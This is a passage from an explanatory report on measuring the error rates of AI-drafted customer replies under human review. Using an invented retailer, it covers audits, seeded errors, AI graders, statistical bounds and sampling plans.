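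Companies could also require reviewers to record what they checked, for example by selecting the sentence on the returns page that supports the reply. A reviewer can't do that without opening the page, though the quota has to allow time for it. Selecting a sentence would be more useful than ticking a box marked "I have checked the returns page". A reviewer in a hurry will tick that box 2,000 times a day, and each tick makes her easier to blame. A model rule that judges in New York's courts may adopt has a similar problem, because a person's signature certifies that they have carefully reviewed any AI-assisted document they file. Williams objects that courts ask for such procedures because they lack evidence about how often the tools fail, and that the burden falls on those least able to carry it, such as people without a lawyer.

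Quotas should not discourage reviewers from rejecting drafts. A company can count time instead of approvals, so that spending ten minutes on a difficult case doesn't count against a reviewer. It can also make rejecting a draft as easy as approving it, and let reviewers pass a case to a colleague without writing an explanation first. Some reviewers might then reject difficult drafts to avoid work, but a supervisor can detect this by reading a few of their rejections.

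Customers can already hold the company responsible, so placing responsibility on the organisation mostly changes what happens inside it. The manager who sets the quota should answer for the errors it makes likely. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related argument that the law should recognise that failures are often outside the reviewer's control and avoid "scapegoating" her. Reviewers who face no consequences may stop trying, but a company can reduce this risk by judging them on whether they followed a feasible procedure rather than on whether an error got through.

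Crootof and colleagues describe American railway rules that require companies to document their assumptions about how well people will perform, so that they can later compare those assumptions with experience. The retailer could similarly write down that it expects reviewers to catch 60% of errors at two minutes a draft, name the manager who approved that figure, and test it.

A company that can't afford enough reviewers could have the ones it employs check fewer drafts more carefully. The retailer's five reviewers have a total of 40 hours a day, enough to spend two minutes on each of 1,200 drafts. If they check a random 1,200 before sending and catch 60% of the defective drafts in that sample, they stop about 29 of the day's 400 defective replies. If they glance at all 10,000 and catch 10% of the defective ones, they stop 40. Careful review of the sample therefore stops more defective replies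 only if glancing catches less than 7.2% of them.

If software can pick out the 1,200 riskiest drafts and these include half of the defective ones, careful reviewers stop 120 defective drafts. Alternatively, the retailer could use the same 40 hours to spend five minutes on each of its 200 gas safety messages and two minutes on each of 700 others. The remaining 9,100 replies would go out unread, with no reviewer's name beside them, and the manager who made that choice would have to answer for them.

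## What approval logs and customer data show about accuracy

The manager who decides which replies can go out unread needs to know how often the drafts are wrong. The approval log records only how often reviewers approved them. If the invented retailer's reviewers approved 98% of last month's drafts, it doesn't follow that 98% were right.

### One rejection rate, many defect rates

Count a draft as rejected if the reviewer either stops it or corrects an error in it. If reviewers never reject a good draft, the only drafts they reject are the defective ones they catch, so

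rejection rate = p × d

The log contains the rejection rate, but neither p nor d. With 10,000 drafts a day and a rejection rate of 2%, the retailer could be in any of these positions:

| Defect rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Drafts rejected a day | Errors that reach customers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% | 200 | 50 |
| 4% | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 800 |

A good model with careful reviewers produces the same approval log as a poor model with reviewers who barely check the output, but the poor model's customers receive 16 times as many errors.

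The log is consistent with any defect rate p from 2% to 100%, because reviewers who catch a fraction 2%/p of the defects will always reject 2% of the output. The escape rate is p minus the rejection rate, so it could be anything from 0 to 98%. Another million approvals would give a more precise estimate of the rejection rate but wouldn't rule out any row of the table.

A change in the rejection rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the retailer starts with a defect rate of 2.5% and a catch rate of 80%, and its rejection rate then falls from 2% to 1%. If the model has halved its errors, the number of defects reaching customers falls from 50 a day to 25. If reviewers have instead become half as likely to catch an error, it rises to 150. A manager who assumes that the model has improved might therefore relax review when reviewers are actually missing more errors.

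Reviewers also reject some good drafts. If they reject a share f of them, the rejection rate becomes p × d + (1 − p) × f, so a rate of 2% could come from a model that makes no errors if reviewers reject 2% of good drafts. Interpreting the agreement rates between doctors and AI in Utah's prescription pilots also requires knowing how carefully the doctors checked.

### Edits and time

Companies often count how many AI drafts their staff use and how much staff change them, but both figures depend heavily on how "use" and "change" are defined. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. GPT-4 drafted replies to patients, and clinicians could start from the draft or from a blank page. They started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%). Only 227 of those 529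 replies (43%) used more than 10% of the draft's text, which is about a quarter of all 919 messages.

Orthopaedic surgeons started from the draft in all 27 of their messages, but used more than 10% of its text in only 41% of them. The researchers chose the 10% cut-off partly because some clinicians might have opened the draft by accident and then deleted it.

Neither the 58% nor the 43% measures accuracy. The hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, so a doctor whose patient wanted advice might replace a draft that contained no mistake. A doctor who kept a draft might also have kept its errors. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured use, editing and time, but not errors. The data can't support the "safe use" they infer in their abstract, because clinicians who didn't check the drafts would also have used them.

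The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how serious the mistakes were. One draft in the Dutch study advised a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample, and the clinician's reply advised four. If the clinician had changed only that number, software that compares words would have measured almost no difference between the two texts.

A change in who uses the software can look like a change in its quality. In one American pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and 35.8% at a later follow-up. By then, 17 nurses had joined the original 27 physicians, and nurses may receive messages that are easier to answer. Before the nurses joined, the hospital had improved the model's instructions. Clinicians then gave fewer thumbs-down ratings but used no more of the drafts, so only the ratings suggested that the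 drafts had improved.

Approval time is better evidence of bad review than of good review. A two-second approval shows that the reviewer didn't read the draft, but a two-minute one could mean that the reviewer checked it carefully or was interrupted by a phone call. The Dutch researchers excluded messages that took clinicians more than ten minutes to start answering or more than six minutes to write, because the clinicians had probably been interrupted. This is reasonable for estimating a typical time, but it may have excluded some of the hardest messages.

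### What customers reveal

Complaints come from errors that escaped review, which the approval log can't identify. But customers complain only if they notice an error and think it worth the trouble, so

complaint rate = escape rate × share of affected customers who complain

Complaint counts have the same problem as the rejection rate. Ten complaints a day could mean 50 errors if one affected customer in five complains, or 800 errors if one in 80 does. The customers who complain are also unrepresentative. Someone wrongly denied a refund is far more likely to write in than someone who received one by mistake, and a missing gas warning may produce no complaint until somebody is hurt.

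The number of reopened cases includes customers who return with the same problem. It leaves out people who gave up, and people who phoned instead if the company gives each call a new case number. If the company counts only cases reopened within a week, it also misses the customer who learns after a month that her refund never arrived. The number may also include customers who received a correct answer and reopened the case to ask about something else.

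A resolution rate is the share of cases the company considers settled, and software may mark a case as settled just because the customer stopped writing. The woman who was promised a full refund for her gas heater would probably stop writing, so her case would count as resolved until the company refused to pay.

The rate also depends on what customers ask about. In the 2023 Gartner survey, it was 58% for returns and cancellations and 17% for billing disputes. At those rates, a company that received equal numbers of each would have an overall rate of 37.5%. If returns and cancellations rose to four-fifths of cases after Christmas, the overall rate would rise to about 50% even if the chatbot had not improved.

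Satisfaction scores record how customers felt about a reply, often before they could know whether it was right. In a small study that Hu and colleagues describe, 30 laypeople were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies, but their satisfaction did not always match clinicians' ratings of the information. In another study, of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, satisfaction fell slightly when people learned that AI had helped write a reply. Disclosing the use of AI could therefore lower a company's score even if the advice stayed the same.

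Customer data can still give early warning of problems. A sudden rise in complaints about refund deadlines could reveal an outdated handbook page within hours. The retailer can also check its replies against its own records, for example by searching for every refund it promised after day 30. This finds mistakes that customers were happy to accept, but only where the records contain the right answer.

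### Seeded errors

To separate p from d, the company has to measure at least one of them independently of the reviewers' ordinary decisions. It can measure d with seeded errors. Staff take a set of correct drafts, add a known mistake to each, mix them into the queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The software must keep every seeded draft from reaching customers, even if a reviewer approves it.

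Suppose the retailer seeds 200 errors and its reviewers catch 120 of them, a catch rate of 60%. If they reject 2% of ordinary drafts, and all the rejected drafts are defective, the share of ordinary drafts with errors, p, is 2% / 0.6, or about 3.3%. The escape rate is then about 1.3%, or 133 errors a day.

Seeding works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers stop 80% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, the retailer will estimate that 50 errors escape each day when the true number is 300. Mistakes from past complaints and audits make better seeds than invented typing errors. Seeding many errors can also raise the catch rate, because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the low-prevalence effect).

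A reviewer who rejected everything would stop every seeded error, so the test also needs sound drafts. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested AI graders with a design that would also suit human reviewers. She paired each correct piece of work with a copy containing one error, then measured how much more often a grader flagged the faulty copy than the correct one. She also made harmless changes to some of the correct work, to check that graders were responding to errors rather than to any change. The retailer could give the sound and faulty versions of a draft to different reviewers, so that nobody finds the error by comparing them.

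### Expert audits and blind replies

An expert audit estimates how many errors reviewers miss. The retailer draws a random sample of approved replies, and someone with more time and knowledge than the reviewers checks each one. If the expert finds errors in 10 of 500 approved replies, about 2% of approved replies are wrong. If reviewers also correctly rejected 2% of all drafts, then about 4% of drafts were wrong (p) and reviewers caught about 50% of those (d). The sample size the retailer needs depends on how rare the errors are.

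The sample must be random, because an audit of replies that drew complaints would miss the errors nobody noticed. It also helps to include some rejected drafts, without telling the expert which they are, so the retailer can learn how many good drafts its reviewers reject.

Careful auditing can be expensive. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a well-trained clinician took 92 minutes, on average, to label one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At $120 an hour, labeling each summary would cost $184. A 150-word reply about a refund is much easier to check. If checking each reply takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, auditing 500 would cost $2,500.

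In the same study, Mendel's software found errors that the human experts had missed, though it tended to overestimate the number of errors. Experts also need written criteria for what counts as an error, since the physicians in the study by Small and colleagues barely agreed on which AI drafts were usable.

An expert who reads the draft first may anchor on it, just as a reviewer may. The retailer can avoid this by giving the customer's message to an employee who hasn't seen the draft and comparing her reply with the model's. This is a good way to find omissions, because her reply may include an instruction that the draft lacks.

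The comparison should cover decisions and facts, such as whether the customer gets a refund and by what date, because two good replies can use very different words. In the Dutch study, replies that clinicians started from a blank page had a median word overlap of 16% with the drafts, but this doesn't mean the rest of each draft was wrong. The clinicians had also seen the drafts before choosing the blank page, so their replies weren't blind. When a blind reply and a draft differ on a fact, a third person has to decide which is right, and sometimes it will be the draft.

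### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a later catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be used to estimate the number of errors.

Suppose reviewers A and B check the same 1,500 drafts without seeing each other's decisions. A finds 40 errors and B finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. B found 20 of A's 40 errors, which suggests that B catches half of all errors. If B's 30 errors are half of the total, the total is 60. In general,

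estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so the estimate of 60 implies that neither found the other 10. It also gives a defect rate of 60 / 1,500, or 4%, and catch rates of 67% for A and 50% for B.

The calculation assumes that B is just as likely to find an error A missed as one A found. This assumption usually fails for colleagues with the same training and the same outdated handbook page. Suppose the drafts also omit 40 gas warnings that neither reviewer knows are required. The true total is then 100 errors, but the reviewers' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 60. A's catch rate is 40%, not the estimated 67%.

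The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly checks prices and B mostly checks safety advice, few errors will appear on both lists, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate of how many errors remain. False alarms can also inflate it, so a third person should confirm each error before anyone counts it. When two reviewers do the same job in the same way, errors that both tend to miss are probably the bigger problem, and the retailer should treat 60 as a minimum.

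### Grading by a second AI model

A second language model can grade far more replies than experts can. It reads the customer's message, the reply and the returns page, and marks the reply as sound or defective.

The share of drafts the grader flags can differ from the true defect rate. Suppose 2% of the retailer's drafts are defective, and the grader flags 80% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5% of all drafts. This is more than three times the true rate, and three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

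Graders judge replies much more accurately when they can see the source text the replies should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three graders whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold. Each grader's score was the average of the share of defective items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

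In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the AI answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. One of those passages gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it flagged the answer once it could read the passages.

The grader may not need the whole handbook. Kumar and colleagues found that graders retained 98% of their ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11% of the source. The retailer's software would still have to select the relevant parts of the handbook.

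Some companies also have the drafting model revise its work in response to a grader's comments. This can make the drafts worse. In a test of how well a model followed instructions, comments from a grader that couldn't see the instructions reduced the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise its answer, without giving it comments, raised the share to 87%.

Ghafouri found a similar need for evidence when she tested six openly available models on simulated work in patients' medical records, with 416 planted errors. When the graders saw only the final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct cases. When they also saw the AI's actions, its reasoning and the records it had consulted, they wrongly flagged 6% to 8%. At the retailer, even a 6% rate would produce 588 false alarms a day.

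Together, the graders and a rule-based checker that could read the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. Rules are useful where software can look up the right answer, such as a dose or a refund deadline. A grader with extra medical training did worse than the general-purpose model it was based on, and it was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

AI graders' results vary widely between models and tasks. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers and found that two older models caught only 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the text. The best system in Litvak's similar test did far better, but AI graders still struggle particularly with omissions. A company therefore needs to test its AI grader with seeded errors, just as it tests its reviewers.

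Adding more AI graders may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one grader was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three other models was wrong in the same way in 82 of them. If a company used models this similar for capture-recapture, the large overlap in the errors they caught would suggest that almost none remained, even if the models had all missed the same ones. A person and a model may share fewer blind spots.

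### Correcting the grader with human labels

A company can correct a grader's bias by having people check some of the same drafts. One way is to measure how often the grader flags defective drafts and how often it flags sound ones, then work backwards to the defect rate:

p = (share flagged − share of sound drafts flagged) / (share of defective drafts flagged − share of sound drafts flagged)

For the retailer, this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. The formula becomes unstable when the grader flags sound drafts almost as often as defective ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

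It can also fail when a company changes its drafting model and keeps using the old measurements. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one model grade two others' answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Reusing one model's measurements for both could make the more accurate model look worse, with apparent confidence. The retailer would therefore need new human labels each time it changed models.

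Another method, prediction-powered inference, comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The grader checks every draft, and people check a random subset. The company then subtracts the grader's average error on that subset from its overall result:

corrected rate = grader's rate on all drafts − (grader's rate on the subset − human rate on the subset)

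Suppose the grader flags 6.5% of the retailer's 10,000 drafts. People check 500 of them and find 11 defective (2.2%), while the grader flags 33 of the same 500 (6.6%). The grader's rate on the subset is 4.4 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate for all 10,000 drafts is 6.5% − 4.4%, or 2.1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average. Because people check a random subset, the grader's error there is, on average, the same as its error on all the drafts. This holds however bad the grader is, but a bad grader makes the estimate less precise. With a true defect rate of 2% and 500 human labels, the paper's variance formula gives these 95% margins of error:

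| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.2 points |
| With a grader that flags 80% of defective drafts and 5% of sound ones | 2.0 points |
| With a grader that flags 90% of defective drafts and 0.5% of sound ones | 0.8 points |

The retailer would do better to ignore the grader that flags 5% of sound drafts, because its false alarms add more uncertainty than the extra 9,500 drafts remove. With the more accurate grader, 500 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,200 would without a grader. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids most of the added uncertainty by giving less weight to a poor grader.

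The rule of thumb in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is that a grader is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The two graders in the table have squared correlations of about 0.18 and 0.70.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) reports that a grader no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The retailer's drafts are right 98% of the time, so a grader would have to be right more than 98% of the time to save more than half the labels.

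A grader's uncorrected scores can be unreliable even when it agrees with people most of the time. If 98% of drafts are sound, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 98% of the time and find no errors. Arawjo gives an example in which a grader had what researchers call "substantial agreement" with people, but its uncorrected scores would have led to a false finding.

The correction also adjusts the grader's results to match the human labels, which may be wrong. If the people who check the 500 drafts don't notice missing gas warnings, the corrected defect rate will exclude those defects too. The company must keep these 500 drafts separate from any examples it used to improve the grader, or the grader will look more accurate than it is.

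### A dispute over a published error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. In a press release, the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). A hallucination is a statement that the AI made up. The company later advertised a severe rate below one in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit it had announced in 2023.

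Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated these later claims. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that his office found the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have deceived hospitals. In 2024, the two sides settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, in which Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. The company agreed to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance and what harm those products could cause. It maintained that its figures were right and said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

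The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true error rate. One difficulty is deciding which errors count as severe. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a medical consultation summary. If it falsely states that the patient was vomiting, the patient could receive the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife would probably do no harm. Pieces said the industry lacked a system for classifying such risks and that it was working on one.

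Checking such a low rate would also take a lot of work. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe error, experts would have to read 100,000 summaries on average to find one. At 92 minutes each, that would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person.

In the 2023 press release, a medical officer at a Houston hospital cited how little clinicians edited the summaries as further evidence that the summaries were good. But clinicians also make few edits when they don't notice errors. The company attributed its low error rate partly to human supervision, so a hospital could not use that rate to justify removing it.

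## How much evidence is enough to reduce review

An audit can find no errors even when some exist, because a small sample can easily miss a rare mistake. A clean result still limits how high the true error rate could plausibly be, since a high enough rate would make that result very unlikely. This limit depends mainly on how many replies the company has checked.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of drafts is defective and errors occur independently. Each draft has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that n drafts are all sound is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

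(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above the bound, a sample of size n would be clean less than one time in 20.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, the rate at which the chance of finding one error or none is 5%.

| Cases checked | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error |
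|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

The hypothetical retailer sends 10,000 replies a day. If reviewers check a sample of 250 and find no errors, the retailer could still be sending 120 wrong replies a day. If they check 3,000 and find none, it could still be sending ten.

A company that needs to show an error rate below 0.1% must check about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 if it finds one error. It should plan for the larger sample, because good models often fail a test that allows no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake.

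### How low the bound has to be

The bound should be below the break-even defect rate, c / (d × L), at which a review costs as much as it saves. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives the number of error-free cases a company needs:

n = 3 × d × L / c

If each review costs $1 and catches 60% of errors, the retailer would need 1.8 clean cases for every dollar an error costs before it could stop reviewing. That is 90 cases for drafts whose errors cost $50 and 36,000 for drafts whose errors cost $20,000.

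The first figure is easy to reach, even if the sample contains a few mistakes. If an expert finds five errors in 500 routine replies, the upper bound is about 2.1%, below the break-even rate of 3.3%. At $5 a reply, that audit costs $2,500, about a quarter of what the retailer spends on review in a day.

For gas safety messages, by contrast, it is cheaper to keep reviewing every message than to prove review unnecessary, unless the model stays the same for years. The retailer receives 200 of these messages a day, so collecting the 36,000 needed would take 180 days, and an expert audit of them would cost $180,000. Reviewing every gas message costs $200 a day, so the same money would pay for 900 days of review. The retailer could instead use its ordinary reviewers' decisions at no extra cost, but they miss 40% of errors, so it would need 60,000 messages with no errors found, which would take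 300 days.

Severe errors need their own count and bound. If none of the five errors in the routine sample was severe, the sample shows only that severe errors occur in fewer than about 0.6% of routine replies, which could still mean 59 a day. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding how much human review an AI system needs. The test lets a company set a limit on severe events in addition to its target for overall reliability. It also requires the cautious end of the estimate, not just the observed success rate, to meet the target.

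### What weakens the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the checked cases are independent, that they resemble future ones, and that the checker finds every error. These assumptions can all fail for customer messages.

A sample with no errors can still provide very little evidence about a particular group of messages. Of 3,000 random messages to the retailer, only about 60 would concern gas safety. If the sample contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.1% for all messages but 5% for gas safety messages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with a model that must keep its average error rate below 10% on an equal mix of easy and hard questions. The model could meet that target while getting 1% of the easy questions and 18% of the hard ones wrong.

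Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. If the 3,000 clean replies draw on just 30 handbook pages, and errors come only from incorrect pages, the retailer has tested only 30 pages. The upper bound on the share of incorrect pages is then about 10%. Chatrath and colleagues advise grouping cases by customer, account or site where cases in a group tend to go wrong together. They also treat several runs of the same task as one case.

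Checking the data repeatedly makes a good result more likely to appear by luck. Suppose the retailer restarts its count after every error and ends review as soon as it reaches 3,000 clean drafts in a row. A model with a defect rate of 0.2%, twice the bound, would pass after about 202,000 drafts on average, which is only 20 days of messages. Similarly, a manager who tries ten prompts on the same 500 messages and keeps the best one may have picked a prompt that was just lucky. To avoid this, Chatrath and colleagues choose the arrangement on one set of cases, freeze it and test it on another. If it fails, the company cannot adjust it and test it again on the same cases.

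If checkers find no errors in n drafts but catch only a fraction d of the errors present, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 / (n × d). For 3,000 drafts, that is 0.17% if checkers catch 60% of errors and 0.3% if they catch a third. Checking more drafts can't rule out omissions that the checkers don't recognise.

Hostile users are a different problem because they choose their messages to cause errors. If a customer discovers a sentence that makes the model promise a refund and posts it online, an error that appeared in none of last month's 30,000 messages could appear in hundreds tomorrow. The retailer can pay people to look for such sentences, but if they find none, the retailer still won't know the error rate. A fixed limit on what the software may promise is better protection.

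### Which changes restart the count

Old evidence describes the system that produced it. When something changes, the company has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

| Change | What to count again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a supplier's update to the current one | Everything |
| New general instructions to the model | Everything |
| A new returns policy or handbook page | Replies that depend on it |
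| A new product, language or group of customers | Replies about that product or to those customers |
| A looser rule for which drafts go out unread | Unread replies under the new rule |
| New reviewers or a higher quota | The catch rate, but not the defect rate |

The quality of an AI tool's answers can change even when the company changes nothing. Williams points out that performance is often unstable within a single named version of a model, and that an unchanged tool starts giving stale answers when the law changes. Answers about a heater also go stale when the manufacturer recalls it. This is another reason to keep checking a sample of answers after full review ends.

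Collecting all the evidence again after each small edit would be wasteful. If the retailer only changes how its replies greet the customer, it can run 300 old messages through both versions and compare the decisions and facts in the replies. If none differ, the edit probably changes the decisions or facts in fewer than 1% of replies. That may be enough to carry over the evidence on routine replies, but not the evidence on gas safety, where 1% is far too high.

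### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

A company doesn't have to make a single decision to end review. In 1943 the American statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for production lines that moves between full and partial inspection as results come in:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a random fraction f of the items.
3. At the first defect, return to inspecting every item.

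The inspector replaces each defective item with a good one. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formula for the long-run share of items inspected:

share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

Only defects among the uninspected items get through, so the outgoing defect rate is p × (1 − share inspected).

With i = 300, f = 10% and a defect rate of 0.5%, a spell of full inspection lasts about 700 drafts on average, because defects keep interrupting the run of 300. Sampling then lasts about 2,000 drafts on average, of which the inspector checks 200. She therefore checks 900 of every 2,700 drafts, or a third, and about 0.33% of drafts go out defective.

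Dodge's plan increases inspection when the defect rate p rises. At 4%, runs of 300 good drafts almost never occur, so inspection stays close to 100%. The outgoing defect rate peaks at 0.37%, when p is about 0.7%. The plan therefore limits the outgoing rate without anyone having to know p in advance.

That limit depends on perfect inspection. A reviewer who misses errors lets them through and also mistakes bad runs for good ones, so the plan relaxes too soon:

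| Catch rate | Checked when p = 0.5% | Defective when sent | Checked when p = 4% | Defective when sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0.33% | Almost 100% | Almost none |
| 60% | 21% | 0.44% | 99% | 1.6% |
| 33% | 15% | 0.47% | 86% | 2.9% |

If reviewers catch a third of errors, a model that is wrong 4% of the time would sometimes qualify for reduced review. The company should measure the catch rate, for example by planting known errors, before it relies on a run of approvals.

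Dodge's plan would also be hard to staff. With a defect rate of 0.5%, the retailer would switch between full review and sampling about seven times a day, and full review needs 48 reviewers while sampling needs only five. In 1951, Dodge and his colleague Torrey proposed a less strict version, in which sampling continues after a defect unless another turns up within the next k inspected items, where k usually equals i. In the example, this reduces the share checked from 33% to 22% and raises the outgoing defect rate from 0.33% to 0.39%. A third version also checks the four items that follow the first defect, to protect against a sudden drop in quality.

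Dodge assumed that the defect rate stays constant. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still limits the outgoing defect rate without that assumption, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz gives this worst case as (1 − f) / (1 + i × f), which is 2.9% in the example, about eight times the limit for a stable process. He explains that it would take an "evil demon" trying to outwit the inspector. The demon sends 300 perfect drafts to earn reduced inspection, then only bad ones. On average the inspector catches the tenth bad draft, after nine of the 310 drafts have gone out defective.

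Hryniewicz notes that critics find this worst case unrealistic for a factory. It is more plausible for AI drafts, because a supplier could update the model just after the retailer relaxes its review.

Australia uses a similar rule at its border. Inspectors check every consignment of food that poses a medium or high risk to public health, according to the Department of Agriculture's *Imported Food Inspection Scheme*. After five passes in a row they check 25% of consignments, and after 20 more they check 5%. One failure brings back full inspection. The record is separate for each producer, country of origin and type of product, so a good record for one producer's cheese doesn't reduce checks on another's.

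Twenty-five passes are weak evidence, since they leave an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate. The public is protected mainly by the return to full inspection after a failure. This helps when the first failure indicates problems in later consignments, but it doesn't protect people who have already eaten food from an uninspected consignment.

Results collected under a switching rule also give a misleading defect rate, because the stopping point depends on the results. In *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, Decrouez and Robinson simulated a plan that required 50 good items in a row before switching from full inspection to sampling. When the true defect rate was 1%, estimates made at the first switch averaged 0.71%. Estimates made after the next sampling phase, which always ends in a failure, averaged 1.22%. A manager who calculates the defect rate on the day a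 team qualifies for reduced review will therefore tend to underestimate it. Averaging over several cycles reduces the bias.

### When a sample can replace the gate

Suppose the retailer stops reviewing routine replies before it sends them and checks a random 1% afterwards. This takes 100 checks a day instead of 10,000. An error in 2% of replies affects 200 customers a day and appears in the sample about twice a day, so the retailer will probably notice it within a day or two. But if just one of the day's replies contains a dangerous mistake, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

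If checkers review a random fraction f of outputs, a recurring error reaches an average of 1/f customers by the time it first appears in the sample, counting the customer in the sample. With a 1% sample, that is 100 customers, however long the error takes to reach them. If checkers recognise only 60% of such errors, the average rises to 167 customers by the time they catch one. Managers can therefore ask, for each kind of error, whether they could accept 100 customers receiving it.

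Sampling can replace review before sending where errors recur and the company can still put them right after finding them. It would probably be enough for a wrong return deadline, which does little harm and recurs until someone corrects the handbook page. The retailer can search its sent replies for the false date and write to the customers who received it. Sampling would not be enough for a missing gas warning, because a later correction cannot help someone who has already been hurt.

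A sample is slower to reveal gradual decline. If the defect rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the retailer's daily sample of 100 will contain about two errors instead of one, a difference that chance often produces. Over a week, the samples will contain about 14 errors instead of seven, a difference that chance rarely produces. A company that wants to notice a doubling within a day has to check several times as many replies.

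### Releasing drafts by confidence score

Unlike random sampling, selective prediction uses information about each draft to decide whether a person reviews it. The software gives every draft a confidence score, sends those above a threshold to the customer and passes the rest to a person. The score might come from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, or from how often its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Asking the model how sure it is tends to produce scores that are too high, according to *LoMASA* (2026), a paper on an assistant that prepares sales quotes.

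To choose a threshold, a company needs a set of drafts that people have marked as right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to use them. For each possible threshold, the company calculates an upper bound on the error rate among the drafts it would release. It then picks the threshold that releases the most drafts while keeping the bound within the target error rate. Suppose 1,600 of 2,000 marked drafts score above some threshold and eight of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.9%, so the threshold meets a target of 1% but not one of 0.75%.

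Testing many thresholds on the same drafts is another form of repeated looking. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids this by testing the strictest threshold first, then progressively looser ones, and stopping at the first that fails.

His method is a form of conformal risk control, which uses marked examples to keep the expected loss on new cases below a chosen limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its scores are accurate, though the method releases fewer drafts when the scores are poor. Conformal methods assume that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), the standard version also requires a loss that has a maximum and changes in only one direction as the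 threshold moves. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers an average over all messages, so gas safety messages need their own threshold.

No score can avoid holding some drafts back if the model's error rate μ is above the target α. Kotte gives the minimum share to hold back as

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

when an error counts as a complete failure. If 4% of the retailer's drafts are wrong and the target is 1%, it must hold back at least 3%, or 303 drafts a day, even with a score that picks out only wrong ones. Real scores are much less precise, so the retailer would have to hold back many more.

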